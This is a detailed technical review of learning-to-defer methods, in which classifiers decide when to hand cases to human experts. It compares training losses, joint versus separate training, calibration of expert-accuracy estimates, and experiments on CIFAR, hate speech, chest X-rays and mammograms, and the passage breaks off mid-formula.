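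The classifier trained with the mixture loss almost never deferred when k was below 8. It eventually fitted its training images perfectly, so its training loss fell to zero, while the expert's loss stayed the same. Deferring could then no longer reduce the training loss, even though the classifier still made mistakes on new images. The published method had two labels and an expert who stated probabilities, so this experiment did not test it in its original form.

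Training with the mixture loss would also lead to wrong decisions even with unlimited data. In the multiclass version that Mozannar and Sontag analysed, the best rule under this loss defers when the expert's error probability is lower than the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. For class probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the entropy is about 0.90 using natural logarithms. The rule would therefore defer even to an expert who is wrong 80% of the time, although the classifier is wrong only 40% of the time.

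On CIFAR-10, the new loss helped most when training data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, k = 5 and α = 1, the classifier and expert together reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for the older method of comparing confidences. The classifier handled only 36% of the images under the new loss, while under the older method it handled 73% even though it got 41% of those wrong. With all 50,000 training images, the classifier handled about 72% under both methods, and its accuracy on them was 95.4% with the new loss and 92.5% with the older method. Mozannar and Sontag attributed the difference to their method training one network where the older one trains two.

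They repeated the test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with an expert who was right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the rest. For k between 30 and 90, the new loss with α = 1 beat the older method by an average of 1.6 points. It also deferred more often, sending the expert about 25% of the images at k = 50, compared with 13% for the older method. Even a modest fee for each query would therefore have reduced or reversed its advantage.

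### An expert drawn from human labels

CIFAR-10H contains about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a typical annotator by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. This annotator was right on 95.2% of images overall, from about 91% of cats to 98% of horses. The errors therefore came from real people, but not from any one person with consistent strengths and weaknesses.

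The 50,000 training images had true labels but no human answers. The researchers split the other 10,000 images evenly between training and testing. They trained a network to predict when the annotator would be wrong, used its predictions in place of the missing human answers for the 50,000 images, and then trained with the new loss on all the training data. This was possible because the only thing the loss requires about the expert's answer is whether it was right.

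Over ten random splits, the combined accuracy was 96.29%, against 95.09% for the older method of comparing confidences, which did no better than the annotator alone. The new system classified 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of them right, while the older one classified 79% and got 96.1% right. Fine-tuning on the human answers instead of filling in the missing ones gave a combined accuracy of 96.03%, so most of the gain did not depend on filling them in.

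### Hate speech and chest X-rays

The next task was to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Mozannar and Sontag gave the simulated expert different error rates depending on whether a language model had identified a tweet as African-American English. The new loss had no clear advantage over comparing confidences. When the expert was equally reliable on both groups, the new loss reached 93.36% and comparing confidences reached 93.22%. When the expert was less reliable on African-American English, the new loss reached 92.91%, compared with 92.42%. When the expert was less reliable on the other tweets, comparing confidences did slightly better, reaching 90.60% compared with 90.42% for the new loss.

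The researchers also measured how much the rate of flagging harmless tweets differed between the two groups. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.031 for the expert who was equally reliable on both groups. Combining the two raised it to 0.45 under the older method and 0.294 under the new one. A combined system can therefore treat two groups less equally than either of its parts does, even as its overall accuracy improves.

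The last experiment used CheXpert, a dataset of more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and covered five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The researchers made each method keep a set share of the cases, which they varied from none to all. They ranked cases by how far the score for ⊥ exceeded the score for the higher-scoring label and deferred the highest-ranked cases.

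They measured performance by AU-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher risk score than one without it. With the simulated radiologist from the first section, who was perfect only on X-rays with support devices, the new method's best AU-ROC was 0.019 to 0.042 higher than that of comparing confidences, depending on the condition. With an expert who had a 70% chance of being right on any image, the advantage was 0.003 to 0.010. Most of the benefit thus came from differences in the expert's reliability that the system could detect from the image. Mozannar and Sontag chose α separately for each condition using validation data, so these results support the tuned method, not specifically the consistent loss.

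Their 2020 conference slides listed an evaluation with real radiologists as ongoing work. The 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues included recorded human judgments of chest X-rays and tweets.

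## Training the two parts together or apart, 2020 to 2026

The loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020 trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. The older method trains the classifier first, then compares confidences to decide when to defer. Both lead to the Bayes rule in theory, but their results can differ when the model is too simple to fit every case or when training data are scarce.

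### A classifier fitted to everyone

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the difference with two groups. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the two labels well. In the larger group no line does, because part of it needs a complicated boundary and the labels in the rest overlap too much to separate using the input alone. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information that the model lacks. The classifier and the deferral rule are each limited to one straight line.

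A classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups at once and probably ends up with a line that fits neither well. It is better to place the deferral rule's line between the groups, send the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier only to the smaller one.

Suppose 60 of 100 cases belong to the larger group, and the expert can only guess in the smaller one. Line A gets 15 cases wrong in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, while line B gets 28 and 2 wrong. Separate training chooses A because it makes fewer errors overall, 25 against 30. Once the larger group goes to the expert, A leaves 10 errors in the smaller group and B leaves 2. The deferral rule cannot make up the difference, because the classifier is already fixed and the expert can only guess on those cases.

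This is why joint training beat separate training in Mozannar and Sontag's simulated two-group problems only with α = 0, which stops rewarding the classifier for fitting cases the expert gets right. With that setting, joint training also matched a pair trained on data that labeled each case's group. Joint training thus helps a limited model only if the loss lets the classifier ignore the cases it should hand over. Later work addresses this problem under the name "realizable consistency".

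Joint training loses its advantage when the model family contains the ideal classifier, the one that gives the most probable label for every input. The Bayes rule uses that same label wherever the system does not defer, so the expert affects only which inputs are deferred. A classifier that is best on every input is also best on the inputs it keeps, so it does not have to give up accuracy on deferred inputs to do better on the rest. A large network may still fall short of this ideal if it has few training examples, and on CIFAR-10 joint training helped most when training images were scarce.

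### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, used answers from real people to compare training the two parts together with training them apart. Their system can see a person's answer before giving its final one, at a penalty of c. They built two designs and trained each both ways.

In the simpler design, one network gives the label probabilities p(x) and another gives a number q(x) between 0 and 1, the weight that the system puts on the person. If m stands for the person's answer, written as a distribution with all its weight on one label, joint training minimises

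ℓ( y, q(x)·m + (1 − q(x))·p(x) ) + c·q(x)

where ℓ is a standard classification loss. When q(x) is close to 1, p(x) hardly affects the loss, so the classifier learns mainly from the cases it will keep. Wilder and colleagues first tried averaging the person's loss and the classifier's loss, much as Madras and colleagues had done, but training was often unstable. The finished system asks the person when q(x) is greater than (1 − q(x)) times the highest label probability. With q(x) = 0.45 and a highest probability of 0.70, it asks, because 0.55 × 0.70 is only 0.385.

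The other design estimates the value of asking the person. One network predicts the label from the input, another predicts the person's answer, and a third predicts the label from the input and the answer together. The system averages over the person's possible answers to estimate how much asking would improve its final prediction, and asks the person when the expected gain exceeds c. The three networks can be trained separately, each on its own target, or jointly, through a smooth version of the whole calculation.

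Wilder and colleagues tested both designs on two tasks. The first used Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers trained on 10,000 images and tested on 4,000, treating one volunteer's answer as the human prediction and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the true label. The second used CAMELYON16, a set of slides of lymph node tissue that may show the spread of breast cancer. A panel of pathologists had read 127 of the slides under realistic time pressure, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the true labels. The researchers used another 270 slides, which had no panel readings, for pretraining.

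The table shows how much joint training reduced total loss (errors plus the penalty for asking) in the design that estimates the value of asking. The averages and ranges cover values of c from 0 to 0.2.

| Task | Network | Average reduction (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 layer | 38.9 | 21.8 to 73.3 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 layers, 50 units | 9.02 | 2.13 to 14.0 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 layers, 100 units | 8.89 | −1.05 to 13.5 |
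| CAMELYON16 | 1 layer | 4.51 | −3.10 to 10.4 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 layers, 20 units | 1.82 | 0.30 to 2.65 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 layers, 50 units | 0.03 | 0.00 to 2.31 |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 2 layers, 50 units | 1.70 | −0.67 to 2.28 |

The benefit of joint training shrank as the networks grew, as the two-group example would suggest. On CAMELYON16 it almost disappeared at 50 units, and with so few slides, not all the differences were statistically significant. Some of the benefit returned when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. In the simpler design, the same change turned a tie between joint and separate training into a reduction of up to 10%. When a model can't avoid every error, it matters more which ones it avoids if some are worse than others.

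The errors also shifted in the expected direction. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors on CAMELYON16 fell in a region containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained system had an error rate of 29% in that region, while the jointly trained one made no errors there but made more in a region where the pathologists were almost always right. However, the total loss fell by only 2%, and the first region held only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the 29% represents very few errors.

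Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, extended joint training to decisions such as what interest rate to offer on a small loan. Past records show the profit or loss at the rate chosen, but not what another rate would have earned. They report that training the decision model and the deferral rule together improved results in this setting too.

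### How much separate training can lose

Charusaie and colleagues analysed how the possible loss from separate training depends on the models' capacity. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a model family can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

Let d_H be the VC dimension of the classifier's family and d_R that of the deferral rule's. For any two families, some combination of data and expert makes separate training do worst compared with joint training. Let Δ be the extra system loss in that worst case, for the families of the given dimensions that suffer least. Charusaie and colleagues proved that

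1/(d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R / d_H.

With d_H = 3, every choice of families has some problem on which separate training adds about 25 percentage points or more to the error rate. With d_H = 100 and d_R = 10, the worst-case increase is at least one point for any choice of families and at most about ten for some. Other families with those dimensions could do worse, because the upper bound does not cover all of them. The theorem applies to two labels and assumes that both approaches minimise the true error exactly, so it leaves out the effects of surrogate losses and limited data.

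Charusaie and colleagues also compared the approaches on CIFAR-10, using Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes. As they enlarged the classifier and kept the deferral rule the same size, the advantage of joint training shrank.

### When expert answers are scarce

A hospital may have confirmed diagnoses for 100,000 X-rays but a particular radiologist's readings for only 1,000 of them. Joint training in its basic form needs the X-ray, the diagnosis and the radiologist's reading for each case, so it can use only the 1,000. Separate training can fit the classifier to all 100,000 diagnoses and use the 1,000 readings for the deferral rule.

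Charusaie and colleagues derived error bounds for this situation, assuming that the model family contains the ideal classifier. One term in each bound reflects the risk that the classifier fits chance patterns in its training data. For many model families, this term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so in the hospital it would be ten times smaller under separate training. The terms for the deferral rule depend on the 1,000 readings under either method. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, separate training did better when the expert had answered for only a small share of the images. Pretraining the joint system on all the ordinary labels narrowed the gap but did not close it when expert answers were scarcest.

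Separate training is not always better when expert answers are scarce, though. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with human labels, a network filled in the missing answers, and joint training then beat comparing confidences. Filling in answers this way depends on being able to predict the expert's errors from a small sample.

A system can also get by with few answers by choosing carefully which cases the expert reads. Charusaie and colleagues proposed a scheme called Disagreement on Disagreements, which starts with a set of candidate functions, each a possible description of where the expert goes wrong. It queries the expert on inputs where the candidates disagree, discards every candidate that the answers contradict, and repeats. A surviving candidate then predicts whether the expert would be right on the remaining cases, and the system trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

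In their artificial test problem, each input was a number between 0 and 1, and the expert was right below 0.3 and wrong above it. If the expert has been right at 0.2 and wrong at 0.6, the boundary must lie between them, so the next question should come from that range. Asking about 0.1 or 0.8 would add nothing. On this problem, the scheme needed fewer expert answers than joint or separate training to reach a similar error.

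In theory, the active scheme needs far fewer expert answers. Reducing the target error from 10% to 1% multiplies the number of answers in the bound by about 200 when the expert answers randomly chosen cases, but only roughly doubles it under the active scheme. However, the guarantee requires that one candidate predict all of the expert's errors exactly, and that some classifier and deferral rule together make no errors. A radiologist who reads the same image differently on different days would violate the first requirement.

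### Adding deferral to a locked diagnostic model

Joint training is often not an option. A hospital may buy diagnostic software that the manufacturer will not let it modify, or use a model that is too expensive to retrain. A jointly trained classifier also specialises around a particular radiologist, so it is no longer matched to its expert if that radiologist leaves. Joint training can also weaken the classifier's own training signal, which is one reason Narasimhan and colleagues added deferral after training.

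Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) presented CoDoC, a system for such locked models, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a version of which *Nature Medicine* published in July 2023. CoDoC receives only the diagnostic model's confidence score for each image and determines whether to accept the model's prediction or pass the image to clinicians.

CoDoC learns from a tuning set that records the model's score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' verdict for each case. It uses these to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better, given a chosen balance between sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). A tuning set contains few cancers, so many pairs of thresholds may fit it equally well. CoDoC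 therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to find a single range for deferral.

CoDoC compares the model with the clinicians, so it can learn that the clinicians do better at some scores than at others. But it must treat two images with the same score alike, even if clinicians would find one much easier.

The main test used British mammograms from 2012 to 2015. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the deferral rule on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose its settings. The test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

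| Who decides | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |

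The version in the last row gave about 200 fewer false positives than ordinary double reading, without missing more cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. They also report 66% less work for clinicians.

The version set for sensitivity found about 14 more of the 414 cancers than double reading, but raised about 250 more false alarms. Its specificity still counted as no worse because the statistical test allowed a margin of five percentage points. The version that relied least on human readers needed a single reader for about 15% of cases. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, and its specificity was slightly higher, but it found about 13 fewer cancers.

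On one American dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 50.0% and raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%. The researchers also tested it with five commercial products for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. False positives fell by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the score could have improved results significantly.

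Google DeepMind (2023) described the work as a test in "a hypothetical medical setting". The study combined the model's scores with verdicts that clinicians had already recorded, so it could not measure how radiologists would perform if they saw only the cases the software passed to them.

### Learning from two weighted copies of the data

Researchers later looked for better ways to train a deferral rule around a fixed classifier. The method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from May 2026, makes two weighted copies of the training data. One gives more weight to examples the classifier handles well, and the other to examples the expert handles well. A scoring function s(x) then learns to tell the copies apart, and the system defers if an input looks more typical of the expert's copy.

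The weight of each example is exp(−loss/γ), where γ is a positive constant. This formula comes from finding the distribution on which a predictor has a low loss, with a penalty for moving away from the real data. The scoring function minimises

E[ exp(−ℓ_model/γ)·λ₊(s(x)) + exp(−ℓ_expert/γ)·λ₋(s(x)) ]

where λ₊ and λ₋ are the two halves of an ordinary loss for binary classification, one for each copy.

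If only errors count and γ = 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong answer has weight 0.135. Consider inputs on which the classifier is right 60% of the time and the expert 80%. Their average weight is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.654 in the classifier's copy and 0.827 in the expert's. The ratio, 0.79, is below 1, so the system defers. If there is no charge for asking the expert, this method always agrees with the best rule for a fixed classifier, because higher accuracy always means a higher average weight. If there is a charge, the two copies need different values of γ to give the same guarantee. For losses that measure more than errors, the guarantee includes an extra term that may remain even with perfect training.

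Once trained, the scoring function does not need the expert's answer, and moving its threshold changes the share of deferred cases without retraining. However, the consistency guarantee covers only one cost and its matching threshold at a time.

The experiments used image-recognition networks as classifiers and usually larger networks as experts, on CIFAR-100 and a collection of medical images called MedMNIST. On clean data, the new losses and the other methods performed similarly. When some training labels were wrong, some classes were rare, or the expert was accurate only on certain classes, the new losses usually ranked first or second. A simpler method, which predicts the difference between the expert's and the classifier's correctness, beat them in two of these settings but failed badly in a third. All the methods kept the classifier fixed, so the results do not show how much joint training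 would add.

### Deferral without a trained rule

In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) avoided training the deferral rule by using conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible labels. They used separate labelled examples to determine how large these sets must be to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the set for a new image contains one label, the model answers. Otherwise the system defers to the expert who has been most accurate at telling the labels in the set apart. For an image that might show a cat or a dog, this could be someone who is mediocre overall but rarely confuses the two.

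On CIFAR-10 images with human labels, the best version was right 99.57% of the time but deferred about 63% of the images. The model alone reached 92.39%, and choosing the most accurate available person for each image reached 98.95%. On a second dataset, where the strongest model was right 99.14% of the time, the combined system reached 99.40% and consulted people on about 2% of images. These figures use the coverage level that gave the highest accuracy, which a real user would have to choose in advance.

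Bary and colleagues argue that learned systems adapt poorly when experts change. The systems they reviewed needed between 700 and 179,200 labelled samples, and most trained for more than 200 passes through the data. With the conformal method, adding an expert requires only a record of that person's past answers. But in one CIFAR-10 test, the method lost its advantage over the best available person when it had only about 15 answers per label, or 150 for each expert.

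The method has two weaknesses that a learned rule can avoid. It assumes that an expert is equally good on all images with the same label, so it cannot learn that the expert reads blurred images badly. It also uses only the model's uncertainty to decide whether to defer, so it shares the main weakness of the reject option.

### Choosing an approach

Joint training helps most when the classifier cannot fit the whole task and the expert is strong on a group of cases that the system can recognise. It also requires that the same expert stay in place, and that the expert has either given enough answers to train on or makes errors regular enough for the missing answers to be predicted. There is more reason to use joint training when some errors are more serious than others.

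Separate training is better when the classifier is already close to the best possible, when its owner cannot change it, or when there are far more ordinary labels than expert answers. For a locked model and a stable group of clinicians, a rule based on the confidence score needs little new data. If clinicians' accuracy varies widely among images with the same score, a rule that also uses the image could do better, but it needs more expert answers. If the experts change often, the conformal method avoids retraining, as long as each new expert has a long enough record.

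The two-group example suggests a rough check that owners who can retrain their model can run before collecting more expert answers. They can train a second classifier on only the cases that the current system keeps, then compare the two classifiers on new cases of that kind. If the second makes clearly fewer errors, the original is losing accuracy on those cases because it was also trained to fit cases that the expert will handle anyway.

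## Wrong probabilities and underfitted classifiers, 2022 to 2024

Consistency ensures the right decisions only when training reaches the minimum of the loss. In 2022, researchers described two faults in Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss that consistency does not rule out. A network trained with it can estimate the expert's chance of being right at more than 100%. And if asking the expert has a cost, the classifier can underfit so badly that the system does worse than an ordinary classifier that never defers.

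### Impossible estimates of expert accuracy

Let q be the softmax output for deferral. At the minimum of the loss, q equals Acc(x)/(1 + Acc(x)), and solving for the expert accuracy gives

Acc(x) = q/(1 − q).

In the earlier example, an expert who was right 80% of the time had a deferral output of 0.444, and 0.444/0.556 recovers the accuracy of 0.8. But an output of 0.6 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every output above 0.5 gives an estimate above 1.

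Verma and Nalisnick illustrate the problem with two equally likely labels and an expert who is always right. At the minimum of the loss, the outputs are 0.25 for each label and 0.50 for deferral. Since deferring is clearly the best choice, one might expect a deferral output close to 1, and they suspect that training often produces such solutions. An output of 0.98 leads to the same correct decision as 0.50, so the fault doesn't affect the system's accuracy. However, the formula then gives an expert accuracy of 49 instead of 1.

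They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated expert accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Capping these estimates at 1 makes them valid probabilities, but they are still too high, because the expert was right at most 75% of the time on any class. With the cap, the average gap between estimated and observed accuracy (the calibration error) was 7.58%.

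Using q itself as the estimate is much worse. Its calibration error was 37.15% for an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on the other three. Most of that error follows from the formula, which implies that q should be 0.50 for classes where the expert is always right. That is 50 points too low, and 70% of the images belong to those classes.

### A separate question for each output

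Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with a one-vs-all loss, which treats the K + 1 outputs as separate yes-or-no questions. The first K ask whether each label is the true one, and the last asks whether the expert is right. Let φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is small when the score z is large and positive. The loss on one example is

φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + 1[m = y]·φ(g_⊥) + 1[m ≠ y]·φ(−g_⊥).

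The expert's answer affects only the last two terms. Averaged over all cases with the same input, they come to

Acc(x)·φ(g_⊥) + (1 − Acc(x))·φ(−g_⊥).

This is the usual loss for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. Its derivative with respect to g_⊥ is σ(g_⊥) − Acc(x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. So σ(g_⊥) equals the expert accuracy at the minimum, with no further conversion, and it never exceeds 1.

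The same argument shows that σ(g_k) equals the class probability η_k(x). A higher score always means a higher probability, so deferring when g_⊥ is the highest score follows the Bayes rule. With class probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an expert accuracy of 0.8, the four outputs are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. The softmax gave 0.333, 0.167, 0.056 and 0.444 instead.

One disadvantage of the one-vs-all approach is that the K label outputs of a real network may not add up to 1, so Verma and Nalisnick use only the largest as a probability. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

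In the CIFAR-10 test with the 75% expert, the new loss reduced the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. With the expert who knew seven classes, the error was 1.68%, compared with 3.32% for the capped softmax estimate. The error in the classifier's own probabilities fell less, from 7.92% to 6.92%, but standard methods can recalibrate the classifier after training.

The researchers also used HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. Their simulated expert was a second network that received extra information, such as the patient's age, and was right 74% of the time. The distance between the distributions of predicted and true expert errors was 8.02 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.72 for the softmax loss.

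In these experiments, the one-vs-all system had a small but steady advantage in accuracy on CIFAR-10, was more accurate than the alternatives on hate speech and galaxy images, and was about level with the best of them on skin lesions. Recalibrating its estimate of expert accuracy after training raised the system's accuracy slightly further.

### Whether the softmax was to blame

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the impossible probabilities to the symmetry of the loss rather than to the softmax, which had seemed to be the cause. A loss is symmetric if it treats all K + 1 options alike, so that swapping two options along with their scores leaves its value unchanged.

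In ordinary classification, any label may have a probability close to 1, so a loss must be able to represent a 90% share for any label. A symmetric loss treats deferral like any other label, so it can also represent a 90% share for deferral, even though the correct share is never more than half. If the network produces scores that represent 90%, converting them gives an expert accuracy of 9, although accuracy cannot exceed 1. Cao and colleagues proved that every symmetric loss built by the general recipe of Charusaie and colleagues has this problem, provided that probabilities can be recovered from the loss at all. The only bounded estimates available are modified versions of the unbounded one, such as the capped estimate.

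The standard one-vs-all loss for K + 1 classes is symmetric and has the same fault, although it contains no softmax. When the expert is right, the recipe counts the example twice, once with only the true label as correct and once with only deferral as correct. Verma and Nalisnick's version avoids the fault by counting the example once and treating both answers as correct.

Cao and colleagues then built a softmax that is not symmetric. The labels get an ordinary softmax of their own,

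p_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_j exp(g_j),

where j runs over the K labels. The estimate of expert accuracy is

a = exp(g_⊥) / ( exp(g_⊥) + Σ_j exp(g_j) − max_j exp(g_j) ).

The denominator of a contains the deferral term and every label's term except the largest, so a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the exponentials of three label scores are 6, 3 and 1, which gives class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The terms other than the largest add up to 4. For an expert accuracy of 0.8, the deferral term must be 16, since 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. This is greater than 6, so the system defers. For an accuracy of 0.5, the term is 4, so the system predicts. For an accuracy of exactly 0.6, the term is 6, equal to the largest label term, as the Bayes rule requires. With this denominator, the system can still choose the option with the highest score.

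The loss is

− log p_y − 1[m = y]·log a − 1[m ≠ y]·log(1 − a).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the label, and the other two together are the log loss for predicting whether the expert is right. Cao and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent and that minimising it recovers both kinds of probability. They also bounded the classifier's error over all cases, including those it would defer. If the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the classifier's error rate and the system's are each within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

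The table compares four losses on two tasks. On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. ImageNet-16H consists of distorted photographs with answers from real people. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and asking the expert carried no penalty.

| Loss | CIFAR-100: system error | CIFAR-100: cases deferred | CIFAR-100: calibration error | ImageNet-16H: system error | ImageNet-16H: calibration error |
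|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax (symmetric) | 24.05 | 39.75 | 18.70 | 15.08 | 22.92 |
| Standard one-vs-all (symmetric) | 25.29 | 30.92 | 7.47 | 15.15 | 11.68 |
| One-vs-all for deferral (asymmetric) | 22.81 | 20.24 | 6.10 | 14.17 | 11.57 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.48 | 7.37 | 5.58 | 12.59 | 8.13 |

The two asymmetric losses had the lowest calibration error on both tasks, as the theorem suggests, but symmetry does not explain all of the miscalibration. On ImageNet-16H, the symmetric and asymmetric one-vs-all losses were almost equally well calibrated, while the symmetric softmax loss had about twice their error. A bounded estimate can also be wrong, and even the best loss was off by about 8 points on this task.

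Better calibration did not always lower the error, either. On hate speech, the one-vs-all loss for deferral had an error of 9.64%, compared with 8.65% for the original softmax and 8.06% for the asymmetric softmax. When the CIFAR-100 expert was right 94% of the time on its 60 classes, the original softmax had a slightly lower error than the asymmetric one, 18.7% against 19.3%. But it did so by deferring 60% of the images, four times as many as the asymmetric softmax. When the researchers limited deferral to 10% of the images, the error rose to 59.4% for the original softmax and 22.9% for the asymmetric one.

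### When the cost of asking changes

Like a limit on deferral, a change in the cost of asking can arise after training. A hospital might train its system with c = 0 and later find that its radiologists have too many cases. If it has good estimates of both probabilities, it can immediately apply the Bayes rule with the new cost.

If the most probable label has a probability of 0.60 and the expert's accuracy is 0.80, asking the expert is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.20. A hospital whose system only outputs "defer" cannot distinguish this case from one where the expert is only one percentage point more accurate than the classifier. If the system does output a probability but wrongly estimates the expert's accuracy at 1, the hospital will keep deferring such cases until the cost reaches 0.40. At a cost of 0.30, deferring has an expected loss of 0.50 per case, compared with 0.40 for the classifier.

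Narasimhan and colleagues showed that the system loss exceeds its minimum by at most (1 + c) times the average error in the class probabilities, summed over the labels, plus twice the average error in estimated expert accuracy. With c = 0.10 and average errors of 0.04 and 0.03, the excess is at most 0.104.

The hospital could instead put the new cost into the loss and train again. This turned out to cause the second fault.

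### How a cost weakens the classifier

When the expert is wrong and the penalty for asking is c, Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives the true label a weight of 1 + c and every wrong label a weight of c. With 100 labels and c = 0.10, the true label gets 1.1 and the 99 wrong labels get 9.9 in total, so 90% of the weight on this example trains the network towards wrong answers. At c = 0, all the weight goes to the true label.

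Suppose that an image clearly shows a fox and that the expert always gets such images wrong. The minimiser of the loss gives "fox" a probability of only 0.10 and each other label about 0.009. In general, the output for label k on such an input is

(η_k(x) + c) / (1 + Kc),

so the loss shrinks every difference between two class probabilities by a factor of 1 + Kc. At c = 0.10, that factor is 2 for 10 labels, 11 for 100 and 101 for 1,000. The labels stay in the right order, which is why the loss is still consistent. But when the differences are this small, chance variation in a limited training set can easily put a wrong label first. The classifier then underfits, meaning that it fails to learn patterns that it could have learned.

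Narasimhan and colleagues identified the extra weight as a form of label smoothing, a technique that spreads some of the training weight over wrong labels. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert. As they raised c from 0 towards 1, the small network became less accurate even on its training images, and its outputs spread more evenly over the labels. The one-vs-all loss underfitted similarly when they extended it to include a cost.

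Their version of the softmax loss uses the same maximum cost for every example, so it smooths the labels even when the expert is right. As they acknowledge, the original loss smooths labels only on examples that the expert gets wrong, so the experiment may exaggerate the original loss's weakness. But the examples that the expert gets wrong matter most, because the system depends on the classifier for them.

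Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, worked out the effect for an expert who is sometimes right. The loss then shrinks the differences between labels by a factor of

1 + (1 − c)·Acc(x) + Kc·(1 − Acc(x)).

With 100 labels, c = 0.10 and an expert accuracy of 0.8, the factor is 3.72, compared with 1.8 when c = 0. For a perfect expert, the term with K disappears and the factor is 1.9. Underfitting is therefore worst with many labels and an unreliable expert.

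### Adding the cost after training

The losses do not smooth the labels when c = 0, so Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two ways of training without the cost and adding it afterwards.

Threshold correction trains one network to estimate the class probabilities and the expert accuracy, then applies the Bayes rule with whatever cost c the operator chooses, so a single training run works for every value of c. The original softmax loss gives poor estimates of expert accuracy, and the one-vs-all loss can give poor class probabilities when there are many labels. Threshold correction therefore combines ordinary cross-entropy for the labels with the one-vs-all term for the expert.

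The other method freezes the classifier and trains a new deferral score r(x), where a positive score means deferring. Its loss is

1[h(x) ≠ y]·φ(r(x)) + (1[m ≠ y] + c)·φ(−r(x)).

Classifier mistakes raise the deferral score, while expert mistakes and a higher deferral cost c lower it. If the classifier is wrong 40% of the time on some kind of input and the expert 20%, the best score is positive at c = 0.10, because 0.40 is more than 0.20 + 0.10. At c = 0.25 it is negative, because 0.40 is less than 0.20 + 0.25. The cost does not affect the label scores, so it cannot weaken the classifier, but changing it requires retraining the deferral score.

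They tested both repairs using networks that specialised in some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet, as the experts. When the cost of deferring was high and systems deferred few cases, the softmax and one-vs-all losses with that cost built in did much worse than an ordinary classifier alone. Both repairs were more accurate than these losses at most deferral rates, and the gain was largest when few cases went to the expert.

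Threshold correction did slightly better than the frozen-classifier method on the image datasets, but worse over 250 runs of an artificial problem with a linear classifier. A linear model could not estimate the class probabilities well in that problem, and learning directly where the expert did better was easier. Both methods depend on a good classifier from the first stage, and second-stage errors add to first-stage errors.

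### Keeping the cost in a single training run

Liu and colleagues removed most of the smoothing without adding a second stage. The original loss puts an extra weight of c on every label, which ensures that each label is compared correctly with deferral. But the Bayes rule compares deferral only with the most probable label, so the other labels do not need the extra weight.

Nobody knows the most probable label in advance, so the new loss uses the one that the network currently scores highest. In its softmax version, the loss is

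− log p_y − c·1[m ≠ y]·log(max_k p_k) − (1 − c)·1[m = y]·log p_⊥,

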